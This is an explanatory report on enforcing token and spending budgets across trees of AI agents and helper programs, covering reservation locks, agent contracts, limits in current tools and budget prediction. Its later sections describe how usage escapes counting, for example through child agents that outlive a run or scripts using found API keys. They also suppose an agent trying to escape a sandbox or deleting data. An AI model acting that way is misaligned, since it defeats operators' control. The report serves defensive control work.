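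Dividing the budget in advance can leave one helper short while another has tokens to spare. Helpers can share a single balance instead, but then they can overspend together, like the five helpers that shared the last dollar in the earlier example. Reserving tokens before spending them prevents this. If 100,000 tokens remain and helpers A, B and C each need 60,000, only one of them can reserve that amount.

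| Event | The scaffold checks first and deducts later | The scaffold reserves first |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A asks to start | The balance is 100,000, so A starts | A reserves 60,000 and starts, leaving 40,000 |
| B asks to start | The balance is still 100,000, so B starts | 40,000 isn't enough, so B has to wait |
| C asks to start | The balance is still 100,000, so C starts | 40,000 isn't enough, so C has to wait |
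| The running children finish | They have spent 180,000 | A has spent 60,000 |

The scaffold has to check the balance and deduct from it in one indivisible step, usually by *locking* the balance so that only one agent can use it at a time. When A finishes, the scaffold returns whatever A didn't use to the balance. If A used only 35,000 tokens, the balance rises to 65,000 and B can start.

Khan tested this failure with three simultaneous calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. The costs below are in units of $0.00001. Each call was estimated to cost 31 units and actually cost 23, except in the last row, where a much shorter prompt reduced the actual cost to 1.

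| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shared balance without a lock (Python) | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance with lock and reservation (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Balance split between the children (Rust) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Balance split between the children (Rust) | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared balance with lock and reservation (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

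Spending exceeded the budget every time with the unprotected balance and never with the three protected designs, one of which was tested with two budgets. Khan set the model to give nearly the same reply each time, so the 30 runs are little more than one demonstration repeated. The unprotected version also stays within budget whenever the budget covers all three calls, which may be why such bugs go unnoticed in testing.

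The protected versions did less work. Each call had to reserve 31 units, so the lock allowed only one within the budget of 60, although two would have used only 46. Splitting the budget among three children gave each 20 units, which was too few for any call.

In Khan's Rust design, a budget is a value that the program can use only once, so code that gives the same budget to two children doesn't compile. A correctly locked Python program is just as safe, but Python doesn't force the programmer to use the lock.

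In ordinary use, reserving too much can also make a system refuse tasks it could afford. Khan added the budget to an existing agent framework and gave it 40 tasks and five cents. It completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, or about $0.0018 each. It refused the other 18 because it reserved 5.64 times that amount per task, a little over a cent, and had less than a cent left. Having the provider count the tokens in advance allows a more accurate estimate, but took about one to two seconds per call.

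### Reserving, settling and refunding

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) treats each delegation as a contract that states the task, the resources, the time allowed and the conditions for success. A coordinator reserves part of the budget, typically 10–15%, and divides the rest among the agents equally, by estimated difficulty or by request. When an agent finishes, its unused allowance returns to a shared pool. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three equal shares, each agent gets 30,000. If one finishes after using 18,000, its remaining 12,000 join the 10,000 in reserve, and the other two can draw on the combined 22,000.

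The system can count a call's tokens only after the call has finished, so it can prevent the next call but not cut short one that uses too many. Ye and Tan tested the scheme on 50 research tasks, each with a total budget of 100,000 tokens for three agents. They report no violations of the conservation rule, meaning that the allowances always added up correctly. But one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. This overrun breaks the first step of the induction, and at 16,000 tokens it is more than a 15% reserve would have covered.

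In another test by Ye and Tan, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a contract, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens instead of 34,606. The pair solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ye and Tan changed the token limit, the number of review rounds and the prompts at the same time, so the test doesn't show which of these changes reduced token use.

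*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more cautious system, which manages agents much as an operating system manages processes. It counts each use against the limits of the acting process and all its ancestors, and it tracks processor time, memory and elapsed time for programs as well as calls and tokens for models. The children's limits can therefore add up to more than the parent's. A parent with 100,000 tokens could give three children limits of 60,000 each, and its own limit would still hold them to 100,000 in total.

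Before a model call, *Agent libOS* reserves one call and the largest number of tokens that the call may use. Then it settles the reservation according to what happened:

- If the call finished, the system charges the measured use.
- If the call certainly never started, the system releases the whole reservation.
- If a crash leaves it unclear whether the call ran, the system charges the full reservation, unless it has a better measurement.

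Counting a call in full after a crash is sensible because the provider may have done the work and billed for it. Zhang notes that the counters still don't match the bill exactly, since one logical call can involve several attempts.

### Limits in current tools

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) software for testing models and agents, has some of the most flexible limits. Testers can put one limit inside another, but token and message limits combine differently, according to AISI's *Setting Limits*. Tokens used inside an inner limit also count towards every outer one, so a token limit on the whole test covers the subagents. Only the innermost message limit applies, and an inner block of code can switch off the outer one.

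Inspect also gives an agent a new copy of its limits each time another agent calls it as a tool. A helper limited to 10,000 tokens can therefore use 200,000 over 20 calls, unless an outer limit stops it. One of Inspect's time limits excludes waiting and can miss background programs. AISI advises testers to always set a clock-time limit as well.

Even careful software of this kind needs frequent repair. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for October 31 lists a fix for agents that run inside an isolated environment. When such an agent reached its own limit, Inspect used to end the whole test item instead of just that agent, which was safe but inconvenient.

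Commercial products mostly limit individual agents and the shape of the agent tree. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a Claude Code setting that limits the number of turns for each subagent separately. OpenClaw limits nesting depth and the number of active children, and by default it also limits each session to eight child runs at once. Its sample settings give each child run 900 seconds, and a value of zero removes the timeout. With the 900-second limit, a chain of five child runs could last about 75 minutes if children can outlast their parents and each starts just before its parent times out.

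Ye and Tan surveyed eight agent frameworks at the start of the year. All could limit iterations and time, and nearly all fully supported token limits, but none had a conservation rule for delegation.

Step limits are a poor substitute for spending limits. Khan ran a retry loop with a budget of two cents in five existing set-ups, and all five overspent in all 30 runs. Three limited only the number of steps. The other two tracked costs but checked them after each call, so they allowed one call too many. In a related test, Khan reports that step limits allowed an overshoot of up to 1,395% of the budget.

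Operating systems have the same problem with processes as products have with agents. On Linux, an ordinary limit on processor time applies to each process separately, and a new child process starts counting from zero. A *process group* lets the system stop several processes at once, but a process can leave its group. A *control group* is stronger because it covers a process and all its descendants, which can't leave without special permission. It can cap their memory and the number of processes running at once. Its cap on processor use is a rate, such as half a processor, so another program has to track the total processor time and shut the group down when it gets too high.

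| Limit | Covers subagents? | Covers generated programs? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Inspect's token limit on a whole test item | Yes | Only model calls that go through Inspect |
| Inspect's message limit | No, each conversation has its own count | No |
| Claude Code's turn limit | No, each subagent has its own | No |
| Spending cap in Anthropic's agent kit | Yes | Only through the kit's own model calls |
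| OpenClaw's depth and child limits | Yes, but not the total over time | No |
| Linux limit on one process | No | No, each child process starts again |
| Linux control group | Only the software that runs on the same machine | Yes |

No single row covers every resource. A subagent's model usually runs on the provider's computers, where a local control group can't measure it, while a script may use hours of processor time without using any tokens. An operator who wants one budget for the whole tree of agents and programs therefore needs at least a shared limit on model use and a control group for the programs.

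### What escapes the count

Even with both, some use goes uncounted.

- Some models produce reasoning tokens that the provider bills but the user can't see. Khan points out that the usual cap on output doesn't bound them, so a reservation based on that cap may be too small. Providers offer separate settings for reasoning effort, which have to serve as the main limit.
- The provider's reports can be incomplete. If the scaffold cancels a reply partway through, the final usage figure may never arrive.
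- Some jobs outlast the run. Foster notes that an agent may start child agents that outlive it, and rented servers can outlive it too. The scaffold could reserve the full cost at the start. A server that costs $2 an hour and shuts down automatically after ten hours would need a reservation of $20.
- A script may use another account or provider. If it finds a key for a second model service, it can spend money that the budget doesn't include. To prevent this, the operator can block all network traffic except through a gateway that does the counting.
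- Many budgets refill. LaunchDarkly's *Configure token limits* describes a daily limit for a whole organisation. A limit of a million tokens a day allows 365 million a year.

A per-session resource limit resets with every restart, so a project that spans many sessions needs a separate lifetime limit that the restart loop can't reset.

### Can agents predict and respect a budget?

A hard limit often stops an agent in the middle of its work. Foster argues that an agent should instead notice when its budget is running low and simplify its approach or ask for more. To do this, it needs to know how much is left and estimate how much it will need.

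Telling an agent how much of its budget is left is easy and seems to help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents that answered hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. After each action, a small module called Budget Tracker added to the agent's text the number of searches and page visits it had used and had left. With a budget of 100 searches and 100 page visits, accuracy rose for all three models on all three sets of questions, mostly by one to three percentage points.

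On one of these sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the tracker used only about 14 of its 100 searches, because it concluded that it had the answer or was stuck. Raising its budget from 30 to 100 searches barely changed its behaviour. With the tracker and a budget of 10 searches, it got 12.8% right at 6.8 cents per question, compared with 12.6% at 9.9 cents with a budget of 100 and no tracker. The scaffold enforced every budget, so the experiment shows that agents can plan around a limit but doesn't test whether they would keep to one voluntarily. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often exceeded a tight token budget that was stated but not enforced.

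Estimating future needs is harder. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let five models finish tasks without a budget and recorded every step. They then showed each model the first part of its own run and asked how much more it would use. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible within the budget. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, researching on the web, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

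All five models underestimated their remaining resource use more often than they overestimated it on all four kinds of task. A model that does a task well may still be poor at predicting the resources it will use. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most software repair tasks (71.9%), but its actual use fell within its predicted range only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and its ranges were right most often, at 44.3%.

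The models were also late to predict failure. In runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they usually predicted failure only in the last fifth. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model judged it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

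Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates. Its accuracy in judging whether a task was still possible rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but the ranges it estimated contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

This matters for the conservation rule because a parent has to decide how much to give each child. If it underestimates what its children need, they run out before they finish, and the tokens they used may be wasted. The total stays within the budget, but less gets done. Agents' estimates can help divide a budget or stop hopeless work early, but the scaffold has to enforce the limit.

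### Cheap harm and costly search

The main objection to relying on budgets is that they limit resource use rather than the harm people fear. Deleting a company's database may take one command, and sending a confidential file to the wrong person takes one message. An agent with a harmful aim could stay within a tiny budget, as could the scheduled job that makes one short call a month. In Zhang's *Agent libOS*, an action needs permission as well as enough budget, and the budget alone "does not authorize that work". Foster similarly distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has the authority to do. To prevent harm that takes few resources, an operator has to limit the agent's permissions.

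A budget still limits how much searching an agent can do, and many dangerous things take a lot of searching. Suppose each attempt to find a way out of a sandbox has an independent 1% chance of success. The agent then has about a 10% chance of finding a way out in ten attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 500. If every helper and program counts against the same budget, the agent can't turn ten attempts into 500 by delegating them. The limit applies whatever the agent wants, unlike the penalties on thinking that Kinniment considered, which work only through the agent's preferences. It also doesn't require anyone to predict whether a generated program will ever stop.

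Tests of real models support this reply. AISI found that raising the token limit in its cyber-security tests raised its estimates of how long a task a model can complete. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes a wider study with seven sets of tasks. Performance rose with the token budget, and tasks that take human experts longer needed more tokens. A tight budget should therefore prevent an agent from completing the longest tasks.

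The same study found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, and cheaper models and better scaffolds also let agents do more with the same amount of money. An operator who sets a budget to prevent agents from completing certain tasks therefore has to retest it with each new model, using the best scaffold available.
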